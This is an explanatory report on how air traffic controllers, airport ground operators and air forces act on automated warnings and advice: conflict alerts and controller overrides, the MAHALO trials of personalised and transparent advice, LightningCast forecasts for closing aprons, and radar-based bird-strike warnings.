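Controllers depart from the software's advice for different reasons, and a log that records only whether they followed it does not show why. Suppose an alert warns that two airliners at the same level will come too close in 75 seconds, and the software proposes turning one of them 15 degrees to the right. One controller might ignore the alert because she knows that the other airliner is about to climb. A second might believe the alert but plan to deal with it in half a minute because he has a more urgent problem. A third might agree that the conflict needs solving now but choose to turn the other aircraft.

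A controller who doubts that the hazard is real needs software with better information. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the FAA (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), includes a transcript of a conversation in which a pilot asked why low-altitude alerts went off when he flew an approach as published. The controller replied that the system's safe altitudes were wrong, "but we're required to give it". He already knew why the alert went off, so explaining it on his screen would not have helped, and somebody had to correct the altitudes instead.

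Controllers can disagree with the software about how urgent a conflict is even when its prediction is correct. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as the danger grows, and a way to silence them temporarily, like the snooze button on an alarm clock, which would let controllers postpone a problem without losing track of it. In their example, a silenced alert would return if the conflict still existed 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation was now 45 seconds away instead of 75.

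When the controller and the software agree on the hazard and the timing but propose different solutions, the controller needs a quick way to compare them. If there is no time for that, somebody has to decide beforehand whose solution takes priority, as ICAO did after Überlingen.

### Why controllers leave alerts unanswered

Allendoerfer and colleagues matched alerts with voice recordings to check whether controllers had spoken to the pilots or to another controller about the conflict. At five en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, controllers had not done so for 62% of 231 conflict alerts. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated.

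Many of these alerts needed no response from controllers. About half of the aircraft in the en-route conflict alerts had a special status, such as military flights in reserved airspace or training flights whose manoeuvres had been agreed in advance. In the wider sample, 31% of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, so an instruction given after the alert began could hardly have ended them.

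Across all the facilities, including those near airports, controllers also responded before the alert for 67% of the aircraft that received a response. When the first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about nearby aircraft, and 88 seconds for an instruction. In the three cases where the first instruction was clearly aimed at the conflict, the median was 4 seconds. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that controllers can respond quickly when they agree that an alert is urgent.

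Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts told controllers nothing useful. They seem to have added the alerts that followed a response to those that received none:

62% + (38% × 67%) ≈ 87%

This probably overstates the problem, because an alert that sounds after the controller has issued a turn may still show that the pilot has not begun it. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) uses the narrower 62% as its estimate of unnecessary alerts.

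Even that figure covers only how the encounters ended. It doesn't show what the controllers knew, and some may not have noticed the alert. Across all the facilities, controllers left 311 conflict alerts unanswered. None of those cases involved an error, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

After many false alarms, people may learn to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar tracks from around the time of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

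They found that 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often responded before the alert, as they did in the FAA study.

The 47% and the 62% measure different things. The 47% is the share of alerts that Wickens and colleagues counted as false because no loss of separation was pending, while the 62% is the share that nobody answered. The two studies also define a response differently. If a controller only warns a pilot about nearby traffic, the voice recording shows a response but the radar track does not. The studies are not fully independent, because Wickens commented on the data analysis for the earlier one.

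The result is reassuring, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. About 263 of the alerts were true, or about 53 per facility if evenly spread. If controllers failed to respond to 5 of 53 true alerts at one facility and 11 of 53 at another, the second rate would be more than twice the first, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance. If false alerts were common at all five facilities, the comparison also could not show how controllers would respond to a system that rarely produced false alerts.

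Laboratory research had suggested a worse outcome. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a finding that people do better to ignore an alert altogether if it is less than 70% reliable. They expected nuisance alerts to desensitise controllers, but based this on research in other fields, not on their own data. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives the usual explanation, which is that false alarms reduce trust, and people respond more slowly or less often to alarms they distrust. Making too little use of a system that could help is called *under-reliance*.

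Controllers may avoid the effect because they can check an alert against the radar picture within seconds, while somebody with only a warning light has to judge it by its past record. If this is the reason, the finding will not extend to warnings that controllers cannot check, such as a prediction that an aircraft in cloud will go around, or to alarms that people confuse with one another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may disregard alerts if frequent false ones sound the same as other alarms.

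*Over-reliance*, the opposite error, means following a system when it is wrong, or no longer looking for hazards because it has not warned of any. Controllers who act before the alert are still looking. A more accurate system would give them less reason to look, so improving its precision could make each missed hazard more dangerous. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving study in which false alarms had a benefit because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something. The evidence from driving is mixed, though, since participants in one of the paper's own experiments ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

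### MAHALO: advice in the controller's own style

Disagreements over the solution are easier to study in a simulator, where researchers can give different advice about the same conflict. MAHALO's researchers asked whether controllers would prefer advice that resembled their own solutions (*conformance*) or advice that came with more explanation (*transparency*).

An earlier project, MUFASA, had produced encouraging results on conformance. Its researchers showed sixteen controllers replays of their own earlier solutions, disguised as the computer's advice. The controllers accepted these more often than other solutions, agreed with them more and responded faster.

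*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that 34 controllers took part in the MAHALO experiments in Italy and Sweden. The analysis used data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* gives 20 and 16 for the two simulations.) The Italian group averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish group 16.5.

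Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts without advice. These were six situations repeated six times, which the researchers rotated on the screen so that controllers would not recognise them. Each contained two aircraft at the same altitude that would collide if nobody intervened. The researchers then prepared three sources of advice:

- The *personal* model imitated the individual controller. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers built the advice from patterns they found in that controller's solutions.
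- The *group* model learned from the pooled solutions of many controllers, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one. It used a neural network that took pictures of the conflict as its input.
- The *optimised* model ignored the controllers' solutions. It learned by trial and error to adjust a conventional conflict-solving algorithm, with the aim of avoiding losses of separation and keeping detours short.

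Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn for each conflict. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram showing in red the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the two aircraft would be at their closest.

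Each controller saw all nine combinations of three models and three levels of transparency in two scenarios. The aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees in scenario B. The controller could accept the advice or "nudge" it, for instance by adding 5 degrees to the turn. They could also make a larger change by turning the aircraft the other way or changing its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft.

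The simulator paused after each response while controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice (from 0 to 100), how well they understood it and how closely it matched their own solution. They rated their workload at the end of the run. The researchers also measured response time and how much controllers changed the separation the advice aimed for.

### What the controllers did with the advice

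The results differed between the two countries and sometimes between the two scenarios. The overall test was statistically significant for every difference in the table, but some comparisons between individual models were not.

| | Italy, A | Italy, B | Sweden, A | Sweden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation targeted by optimised advice | 6.6 miles | 7.7 miles | 10.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Acceptance | Optimised advice mostly accepted unchanged; personal and group advice mostly nudged | No significant difference | Personal advice mostly accepted unchanged; optimised and group advice often altered | Personal and group advice mostly accepted unchanged; optimised advice often altered |
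| Agreement | Optimised highest | Effect of explanation depended on the model | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
| Workload | No significant difference | Higher as advice became less personal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Faster for personal than group | No significant difference |
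| Average change to targeted separation | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 | No significant difference | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 | Largest for optimised |

The acceptance results are weaker than they look. Westin and colleagues compared all nine combinations at once, and only two of the follow-up comparisons between individual models met their corrected threshold. In Swedish scenario A, controllers with the least explanation accepted optimised advice more readily than group advice, while in scenario B, those with the most explanation preferred group advice. Neither comparison involved personal advice, so the evidence that controllers prefer it comes mainly from the Swedish agreement ratings, and the ratings in Italian scenario A contradict it.

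The workload finding is also weak, because it appeared in only one of four scenarios and the largest difference between models (personal versus optimised) was not significant.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that "optimised" and "personal" meant different things in different tests. In Italy, the optimised model recommended an early, gentle turn and a smaller separation than most of the personal models used. In Sweden, it recommended a later turn and a separation of more than 10 miles. The personal advice for each situation was based on only six solutions, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time. In Italian scenario A, when given the least explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. They did not recognise the personal advice as their own style, so that scenario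 can't show how controllers respond to advice in their own style.

More explanation did not significantly increase acceptance or agreement overall, and the trend was slightly negative. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation made disagreement easier to see. A controller who likes to keep aircraft 7 miles apart can accept a line on the screen without noticing that it is meant to keep them 10 miles apart, but she changes it once she reads the 10-mile figure in the text.

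To test this, the researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. With the fullest explanation in Italian scenario B, the half whose usual separation was closer to the advice typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The researchers devised this split after noticing that controllers' preferences fell into two clusters. If they tested every measure in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, ten of which show a more favourable response from the controllers whose habits were closer to the advice. The pattern is probably real, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

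The experiments provide little evidence about safety, because none of the seven measures counted losses of separation, and changing the separation is not in itself dangerous. In Swedish scenario B, with the fullest explanation, the controllers whose habits differed most from the optimised advice reduced the separation by a median of 3.24 miles. That would typically leave about 7 miles, still above the usual 5-mile minimum. These controllers preferred a smaller margin than the model advised, but neither margin was unsafe.

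Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated" that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The evidence better fits CORDIS's project summary, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, which says that personalisation affected controllers' responses, "but not in a uniform direction".

Professional controllers in a sister project, ARTIMATION, also had reservations about explanations. The project tested 21 participants, about half of them professional controllers and the rest students, who saw a recommended solution alone, with a heat map of possible solutions, or with an explanation told as a story from the data. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which covers both projects, reports that the professionals were generally less optimistic that the visual explanations would improve performance.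 They considered explanations more useful for planning than for work under time pressure. The paper also reports that users rejected some valid solutions only because they did not fit the users' way of working.

### Copy the controller, or differ and explain

Developers could respond to MAHALO by training models to recommend what the controller would do anyway. Controllers would understand the advice without an explanation and could check it quickly. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) see the greatest benefit in advice that closely matches what the controller would do and explains little. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, a companion paper on the project's guidelines, they argue that a system that does the right thing doesn't need to be transparent.

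A model that copies a controller perfectly also copies her mistakes. If she overlooks a third aircraft in a certain kind of conflict, the model will make the same mistake, and its agreement may make her more confident. A copy could still save time or remind a tired controller of what she does when rested. But it cannot offer a better solution than hers, and the prospect of better solutions is a large part of the case for using machine learning. The MAHALO guidelines say that imitation should not be the main aim.

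The alternative is to let the model differ from the controller and explain why. In an invented example, a controller's solution is inadequate in 2 conflicts out of 100, and the model's in 4, independently of hers. A model that copied her perfectly would leave both of her errors in place. If she and the independent model disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, their disagreements would expose an average of 1.92 of her 2 errors. They would also disagree in another 3.92 conflicts per 100 where she is right and the model is wrong.

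She still has to work out which solution is better. Errors rise from 2 to 4 if she always follows the model, but stay at 2 if she always keeps her own solution, which is right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The advice therefore improves safety only if it helps her choose correctly more often than that. An explanation could do harm if it only persuades her to accept more advice.

Disagreeing with the software also takes time. According to CORDIS, a controller with an advisory system still has to devise a solution and then compare it with the computer's. The format of the advice could also steer controllers away from a good method. MAHALO's advice always turned one aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

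MAHALO did not really test this approach. Its written explanations included the separation that the advice was meant to achieve, but not why that was better than what the controller would have chosen. Westin and colleagues propose such explanations as the next step. Until someone tests them, the fact that transparency showed no benefit in MAHALO is only weak evidence against explaining disagreements.

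A compromise seems better than either extreme. The model could optimise the solution but let each controller choose a target separation above the legal minimum. This would remove disagreements that are only about preference, so controllers could focus on the others. Westin and colleagues also suggest adjustable separation, and their results support it better than they support copying a controller's whole style. Advice should appear before the controller has chosen a solution, as the MAHALO guidelines recommend, because afterwards it can only confirm her choice or interrupt her.

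### How to tell whether an override was right

Developers often use acceptance to judge an advisory system because it is easy to count. But it does not show whether controllers accepted the right advice. In this invented example, two controllers each receive 80 good recommendations and 20 bad ones:

| | Good advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Acceptance rate |
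|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Controller B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

Controller A makes no mistakes, while Controller B makes 40, half by rejecting good recommendations (under-reliance) and half by accepting bad ones (over-reliance). Training that raised both controllers' acceptance rates to 90% would make A worse, and would help B only if the extra recommendations he accepted were good.

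The rate also depends on what counts as acceptance. A controller who adds 5 degrees to a recommended turn has accepted most of the advice, but under a strict definition this is a rejection. The Italian controllers in MAHALO could not reject advice, so their acceptance figures are not comparable with the Swedish ones.

The outcome of a single override doesn't reliably show whether it was right, because most conflicts end safely whatever the controller chooses. Investigators can instead estimate what would have happened under each plan by replaying the traffic in a simulator, once with the controller's solution and once with the computer's, and comparing separation, delay and any new conflicts. EUROCONTROL used a similar method in its conflict-alert study, where it judged severity by what would have happened without intervention. If the controller ignored a warning, the replay would leave the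 aircraft on their original paths.

A replay contains only what the system recorded, but the controller may also have known that a pilot wanted to avoid a storm or that a military area was about to become active. Letting controllers give a reason for each rejection with one tap would capture some of this and show whether they doubted the hazard, the urgency or the solution. Experienced controllers could then review a sample of cases without knowing which solution came from the computer. They should also review accepted advice, since reviewing only rejections would never reveal over-reliance.

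Researchers also need to know what the controller would have done without the advice. MAHALO's unaided trials show this, although the controllers were inconsistent enough to make any one prediction uncertain. In a simulator, researchers can include some recommendations they know are wrong. Controllers who reject those and accept the good ones are using the system well, even if their acceptance rate is low.

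## Lightning forecasts and the closing of airport aprons

A lightning warning can give airport staff many minutes to act instead of seconds, and mainly protects people on the ground. Baggage handlers, fuellers, caterers, mechanics and tug drivers work in the open on the apron (the "ramp" in the United States), where aircraft park. Lightning can kill them, so their employers send them indoors when it comes close.

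While the apron is closed, an aircraft at the gate has nobody to fuel it, load it or push it back. Even with clearance to depart, its captain cannot leave the gate without a tug driver. Landings can continue because the closure applies to outdoor work, not the runway. Arriving aircraft taxi to free gates, where their baggage usually stays in the hold, and park elsewhere once the gates are full. If parking space runs out, the airport manager may have to close the whole airport. The National Academies' *Lightning-Warning Systems for Use by Airports* (2008), a US research report, suggests that this is uncommon but has no firm data.

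### Distances and waiting periods

Most companies stop work when lightning strikes within a set distance and resume after a set time without another strike inside it. Each new strike restarts the clock. The National Academies surveyed eight US airports and four airlines, whose rules included these:

| Rule | First measures | Work stops | Work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General outdoor advice (the "30/30 rule") | – | 6 miles | After 30 minutes |
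| American Airlines, Dallas-Fort Worth | Hand signals at 5 miles | 3 miles | After at least 10 minutes |
| Northwest Airlines, eight airports | No fuelling or headsets at 5 miles | 3 miles | After 10 to 15 minutes, by judgement |
| UPS, Louisville | Alert at 12 miles, no fuelling at 5 | 3 miles | – |
| United Airlines, Chicago O'Hare | Alert at 50 miles, preparations at 25 | 10 miles | – |

None of the companies seemed to use the 30/30 rule, which would have been expensive. The National Academies applied it to lightning records for 2006 and calculated that it would have closed O'Hare's aprons 68 times, for 71 hours in total, and Orlando's 126 times, for 143 hours. Shortening the wait from 30 minutes to 15 would have reduced closure time from June to August by 18% at O'Hare and 28% at Orlando. It would also have caused 11 more closures across the two airports, because lightning would sometimes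 have returned after crews went back out.

The report values the time saved that summer at $3.4 million for O'Hare and $6.3 million for Orlando. These figures are probably too high, because the report counts two full hours of delay for every aircraft affected by a two-hour closure, although an aircraft due to leave halfway through might wait only one. About 86% of the estimated cost of such a closure at O'Hare is the value of passengers' time, which is not a cash expense for airlines.

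### What detection alarms miss

An alarm based only on detected lightning cannot go off before the first strike. This matters little when a storm drifts in from 20 miles away, because its earlier strikes warn crews. But when a thundercloud builds over the airport, the first strike may hit the apron.

Some airports also use electric field mills, instruments that measure the electric field at the ground, which strengthens as charge builds up overhead. At Charlotte, two field mills above their alarm level were enough to turn the warning light yellow. A red light required a strike within 3 miles, or within 8 miles if both field mills were in alarm. Red lights at Orlando, Pittsburgh and Tampa also required a strike.

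Smaller airports often have less equipment. Bass (2015) of the FAA wrote to 73 managers of small and mid-size airports for *Survey of Lightning Warning Procedures for Ramp Closures at US Airports* and received 38 replies. Twenty-five of the airports that replied had no lightning detection system, and most of those relied on seeing the lightning. Bass recommends adding short-term forecasts so that outdoor workers get some notice before the first strike.

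### LightningCast

Researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed LightningCast, a neural network that uses satellite images of clouds to estimate the probability of lightning within the next hour. Thunderclouds become electrified when ice particles of different kinds collide in a strong updraft and the wind carries them apart. Weather satellites can detect cloud tops growing colder and turning to ice, though not the collisions themselves.

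*ProbSevere LightningCast* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff, 2022) describes a neural network trained on 76,031 satellite image sections from 2019. Each section combined four views of the same clouds, one in visible light and three in infrared. For every 2-kilometre square, the researchers recorded whether the satellite's lightning sensor detected at least one flash in the following hour. The network learned to predict those labels from the images alone, without radar or current lightning data. It processes a scan of the contiguous United States in less than half a minute.

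The researchers tested the network on five days from each month of 2020. With a warning threshold of about 35%, its recall was 60 to 80% in most places and its precision 50 to 70%. These figures may understate its value to an airport. If the network places a storm one square too far east, the test counts both a miss and a false alarm, but an apron rule with a 5-mile radius would usually give the same result for both squares.

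The network also overestimated the chance of lightning at every level of probability. One likely reason is that the researchers trained it only on sections where lightning occurred in at least 2.5% of the squares, to give it enough examples. Its training data were therefore stormier than the weather it had to forecast in use. It did worse in winter and over parts of the Pacific, where tall, cold clouds often produce little or no lightning.

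To measure lead time, Cintineo and colleagues looked at places that had had no lightning within about 10 kilometres (6 miles) for half an hour. In half of the correct predictions, the first flash came at least 17.5 minutes after the prediction, and in a quarter it came at least 32.5 minutes after. An airport would gain roughly this much extra notice compared with an alarm triggered by the first flash within 6 miles. If clearing the apron takes 10 minutes (an invented figure), the median warning leaves 7.5 minutes to spare. The notice may be longer in practice, because the researchers seem to have counted every five-minute scan before the flash rather than only the first to cross the threshold.

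A higher probability threshold gives less warning. In August 2021, a storm formed over Mississippi, hidden beneath high cloud from neighbouring storms. The forecast probability of lightning passed 25% fifty minutes before the first flash, 50% thirty-five minutes before, and 75% only fifteen minutes before.

The satellite's sensor does not distinguish flashes inside a cloud from strikes on the ground. Some of the predictions counted as correct must therefore have been for storms that never endangered anybody on an apron. In other storms, flashes inside the cloud come first, so the first ground strike would have come later than the measured lead time.

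National Weather Service forecasters have used LightningCast extensively since 2021, according to *LightningCast*, a page from CIMSS, the Wisconsin institute that helped develop the model. Its transfer to NOAA's official operations has taken longer than planned. CIMSS's *LightningCast version 2* gives 2025 as the expected date, while NOAA gives 2026. The transfer was still in progress in May 2026, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2* (2026). That spring, forecasters were testing a second version that adds radar measurements of the part of the cloud where charge builds up. These forecasters advise other people on when to take shelter. No airport seems to have published results from closing its apron based on a LightningCast probability.

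### Who may stop the work

US law requires employers to protect their workers from recognised hazards, so in practice each airline, fuelling company and ground handler can order its own staff inside. The FAA does not decide when ground crews stop work, and the airport's role varies widely.

In 2008, O'Hare airport warned its own staff about lightning but not the airlines. The airlines had asked it to run a central warning system, but it had declined on legal advice, fearing liability. United and American ran separate systems. At Denver, the airport's communications centre used a telephone hotline to alert the airlines, the control tower, the fuellers and the caterers. It issued an advisory for lightning 10 miles away, a warning at 5 miles, and an all-clear after 15 minutes without lightning within 5 miles. Tampa sent automatic alarms to participating airlines but let them decide when to stop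 and restart work.

Some airports claim the power to close the apron themselves. One manager told Bass that the airport could suspend any operation "at any time, for any reason deemed necessary by Airport staff". Another reported that tenants kept working after hearing that the airport's own employees were stopping. Seventeen managers said that the airport makes the decision and 29 said that tenants do, which implies that at some airports both do. The US fire-safety standard requires fuelling to stop when lightning flashes in the "immediate vicinity" of the airport, and the fuelling company and the airport authority must agree in writing on what that means.

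At airports like O'Hare, the organisation best placed to warn everybody gives no warnings because it fears liability for a late one. This is a poor result, and Northwest suggested a reasonable solution. The airport would run one system, and its users would sign a waiver accepting that the information was advisory. All companies would get the same information but could still act on it differently. UPS wanted to keep that freedom because its workers are farther from shelter at some airports than at others.

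### Neighbours on different rules

*Short Term Lightning Hazard Predictions* (Deierling, Steiner and colleagues, 2014) lists three common rules for stopping work when lightning comes within a set distance and restarting after a set time without lightning in that area. They range from 3 miles with a 6-minute wait to 6 miles with a 30-minute wait. Suppose two companies at an airport use the least strict and strictest of these rules, and a storm crosses at 30 miles an hour, producing lightning all the way. The company with the stricter rule stops work 12 minutes before the storm is overhead and restarts 42 minutes after it has passed, so its apron is closed for 54 minutes. The other company stops 6 minutes before and restarts 12 minutes after, a closure of 18 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the wait before reopening.

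During that half-hour, the crew indoors can see neighbouring crews loading aircraft. In *Lightning Impacts on Terminal and National Airspace Operations*, Steiner (2015), of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), reports that this causes confusion and distrust. Many companies avoid the problem by copying the largest airline. At Dallas-Fort Worth, other airlines followed American's flashing lights but decided for themselves when to stop and restart work, and some thought American too cautious.

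Unions have pressed for earlier apron closings, but closings cause costly delays. At O'Hare, the unions had asked United to close the apron when lightning was within 10 miles instead of 7. UPS complained that automated systems were often too cautious and caused expensive stoppages. According to Bass, one obstacle to better rules is managers' reluctance to adopt procedures that might increase downtime.

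Steiner compared the closures that three operators recorded at one major airport over a summer with the closures their own rules required:

| Operator | Closure required by its rule | Closed when required | Open when it should have closed | Closed unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,138 min | 1,201 min | 1,937 min | 156 min |
| 2 | 2,165 min | 1,799 min | 366 min | 922 min |
| 3 | 1,604 min | 891 min | 713 min | 300 min |

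Operator 1 kept working for 62% of the time its own rule required it to stop. Operator 2 was much more careful, but a third of its closure time was unnecessary under its rule. Operators sometimes closed early, more often closed late, and occasionally ignored lightning. Part of the mismatch may come from the data, because lightning networks differ in which flashes they detect and the locations they assign to them. A forecast could help with late closures by giving supervisors time to prepare, but it would do little for an operator that keeps working after lightning has arrived.

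### How the threshold changes the number of closures

An airline that closes its apron on a forecast has to choose a probability at which to act. In this illustrative example, all the figures are invented. The airline already closes when lightning comes within 5 miles and is considering closing earlier on a forecast. Over a summer, it receives these forecasts:

| Forecast probability | Occasions | Followed by lightning |
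|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

Suppose a first strike that catches crews outside kills someone one time in 1,000, and the airline values a life at $10 million. The expected loss from each such strike is $10,000. If closing early costs $2,000 in delays, then under the cost-loss rule the airline should close when the probability of lightning is above 20%. It closes early 110 times, and lightning follows 53 times. If closing early costs $6,000, as it might at a busy hub, the threshold is 60%. The airline closes early only 30 times, and lightning follows 23 times. First strikes catch crews outside 40 times instead of 10.

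If crews reach shelter in time in only three out of four cases, closing early prevents less of the loss, so the $6,000 threshold rises to 80% and the airline closes early just 10 times.

The answer depends mostly on the one-in-1,000 figure, which is a guess. At one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000, which is less than the cost of any early closure, so the rule would never justify one. Without injury data, an airline cannot calculate the right threshold, however accurate the forecast. The airline also has a legal duty to its workers, so it cannot treat their safety as one cost among others.

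Deierling and colleagues found a similar effect with real weather. They applied a radar-based forecast to one major airport for 2013, using a rule of 5 miles and 15 minutes. The forecast combines hand-written criteria into a score and does not use machine learning. With a threshold of 0.1, the apron would have closed 304 times for a total of 361 hours. With a threshold of 1.5, it would have closed 27 times for a total of 25 hours. Under the same rule, four lightning detection networks would have produced 57 to 99 closures totaling 30 to 74 hours, so an airport's choice of network can more than double its closure time.

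### Delays, injuries and reopening

Researchers have measured the delays that closures cause, but not whether forecasts have shortened closures or prevented injuries. NCAR's *Lightning Impacts on Aviation* reports that affected departures leave the gate several tens of minutes late on average. They then spend another 5 to 15 minutes queuing to take off, and arrivals take 5 to 20 minutes longer to reach a gate.

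The National Academies asked six US agencies, including the FAA and the NTSB, for records of lightning accidents on aprons and found no database. The airports and airlines they contacted had noticed a decline in injuries, but without counts or a comparison group, that observation cannot show that warning systems were responsible. One airport in Bass's survey reported that lightning had hit an employee entering a building but caused no serious lasting injury. Injuries may be too rare for a trial at a few airports to detect a change in their number. Such a trial could instead count the minutes that crews spend outside with lightning nearby, as Steiner did.

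A forecast used only to close aprons earlier makes closures longer. To save time, it would have to prevent unnecessary closures or let crews return sooner, and the National Academies consider a faster all-clear the most promising way to reduce delays. LightningCast is poorly suited to reopening decisions for now. It predicts whether there will be any lightning in the next hour, while a supervisor deciding whether to reopen after 10 minutes needs to know about the next few minutes. At the 35% threshold, it also misses 20 to 40% of the squares where lightning occurs, so a forecast below that level is a weak reason to send crews back out early.

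## Bird warnings: air forces close airspace, civil towers pass on advice

Several European air forces restrict or forbid low flying when too many birds are in the air. They measure bird numbers by radar, forecast migration one to three days ahead, and apply fixed limits set in advance. Civil airports face the same hazard with far less notice, and a controller who learns of birds near the runway normally warns the pilot, who decides what to do. The migration forecasts come from statistical models, and only a few of these, mostly outside military use, are clearly machine learning.

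### Why a fighter pilot needs the warning before take-off

Fighters train low and fast, which leaves their pilots almost no time to avoid a bird. *Aeroecology meets aviation safety* (van Gasteren, Krijgsveld and colleagues, 2019) gives an average reported speed of 410 knots, or 211 metres a second, for the en-route strikes it analysed. At that speed, a pilot who sees a flock 500 metres ahead reaches it in 2.4 seconds. Speed also makes the collision worse, because impact energy grows with the square of speed. A 500-gram bird hits an aircraft flying at 410 knots with about 11,000 joules, compared with about 1,300 at a landing speed of 140 knots.

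About 86% of the fighters' en-route strikes happened below 2,000 feet. Airliners climb or descend through those altitudes in a few minutes, while a low-level training flight may stay there. Ground staff can scare birds off a runway but can't clear them from the airspace over a training area, so the practical way to prevent these strikes is to keep the aircraft away from the birds.

### From radar echoes to closed airspace

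Radar detects birds by day and night. Software uses the echoes to estimate the number of birds per cubic kilometre at each altitude, and their speed and direction. FlySafe, a service run by the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI, does this with weather radars in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany. KNMI's *Bird density* (2026) describes a map of all three countries with new data every five minutes.

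Air forces convert the density into a value from 1 to 8 and send pilots a *BIRDTAM*, a bird warning modelled on the general notices to pilots called NOTAMs. A NATO standard has covered these warnings since 1988, but each country decides what its pilots must do at each value. The rules for jets and other fixed-wing aircraft are:

| BIRDTAM value | Birds per cubic kilometre | Netherlands | Germany | Belgium |
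|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under 10 | Risk accepted | Risk accepted | Risk accepted |
| 5 | 10–20 | Warning only | Restrictions | Flying forbidden |
| 6 | 20–40 | Warning only | Restrictions | Flying forbidden |
| 7 | 40–80 | Restrictions | Restrictions | Flying forbidden |
| 8 | Over 80 | Restrictions | Restrictions | Flying forbidden |

Each step from 5 upwards doubles the density. For 10 or more birds per cubic kilometre,

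BIRDTAM value = 5 + log₂(density ÷ 10), rounded down, with a maximum of 8

A bird density of 25 gives a value of 6. At that density, a Dutch fighter pilot may fly after reading the warning, but a Belgian pilot must stay out. Helicopters fly more slowly, so their rules only advise pilots to reduce speed.

A rough calculation shows what these densities mean for a fighter:

strikes per hour = density × frontal area × distance flown in an hour

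Suppose the aircraft has a frontal area of 5 square metres (an invented figure) and flies at 760 kilometres per hour, and neither it nor the birds take avoiding action. It would hit a bird about every 26 hours at a density of 10 birds per cubic kilometre, and about every 3 hours at 80. The air forces of Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland recorded about one en-route strike per 470 flight hours over the periods van Gasteren and colleagues studied, so even the lowest warning value represents far more birds than a pilot usually meets.

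A warning covers squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, about 111 by 68 kilometres over the central Netherlands, up to a stated height. Pilots may fly above that height. On the evening of 11 October 2015, for example, a radar in south-east Belgium measured enough birds to require pilots to stay above 2.6 kilometres under the Belgian rule. A flight can therefore go higher instead of being cancelled, but this does not help crews that need to practise low flying.

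Air forces update the warnings every two to four hours. Until the 1990s they sent the warnings by telex, and most did not reach pilots in time. Faxed maps improved delivery, and pilots now see BIRDTAMs in their flight-planning software. Controllers also broadcast restrictions on the emergency frequency to reach pilots already in the air.

The scale measures how many birds are aloft without accounting for how dangerous each one is, and the radars cannot identify species. Nearly all the aircraft losses for which van Gasteren and colleagues had details involved species heavier than 500 grams. The share of strikes that caused damage was highest in winter, when large numbers of heavy water birds stay in the region. But Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands imposed the restrictions tied to the highest values only in the migration seasons, so a pilot in January may face fewer but more damaging birds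 without those restrictions.

### Forecasts one to three days ahead

A forecast lets a squadron change its programme before crews and aircraft are ready. Weather strongly influences when and how high birds migrate, so researchers can predict migration 24 to 72 hours ahead by combining weather forecasts with past radar records. According to Nature Today's *Mapping busy bird migration airspace together with the Air Force* (2026), the Dutch air force can then move training flights to times with fewer birds.

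Germany put the first such model into operational use. The German model predicts the risk of a strike from several weather measurements, and the current version also corrects the prediction with live radar data. From 2001 to 2012, the Dutch air force used a regression model, an equation whose weights researchers had fitted to weather records and bird counts from two military radars. *Ensemble* models then replaced it. These combine the predictions of several models because their individual errors should partly cancel out. The Dutch ensembles predict migration at each radar site hour by hour.

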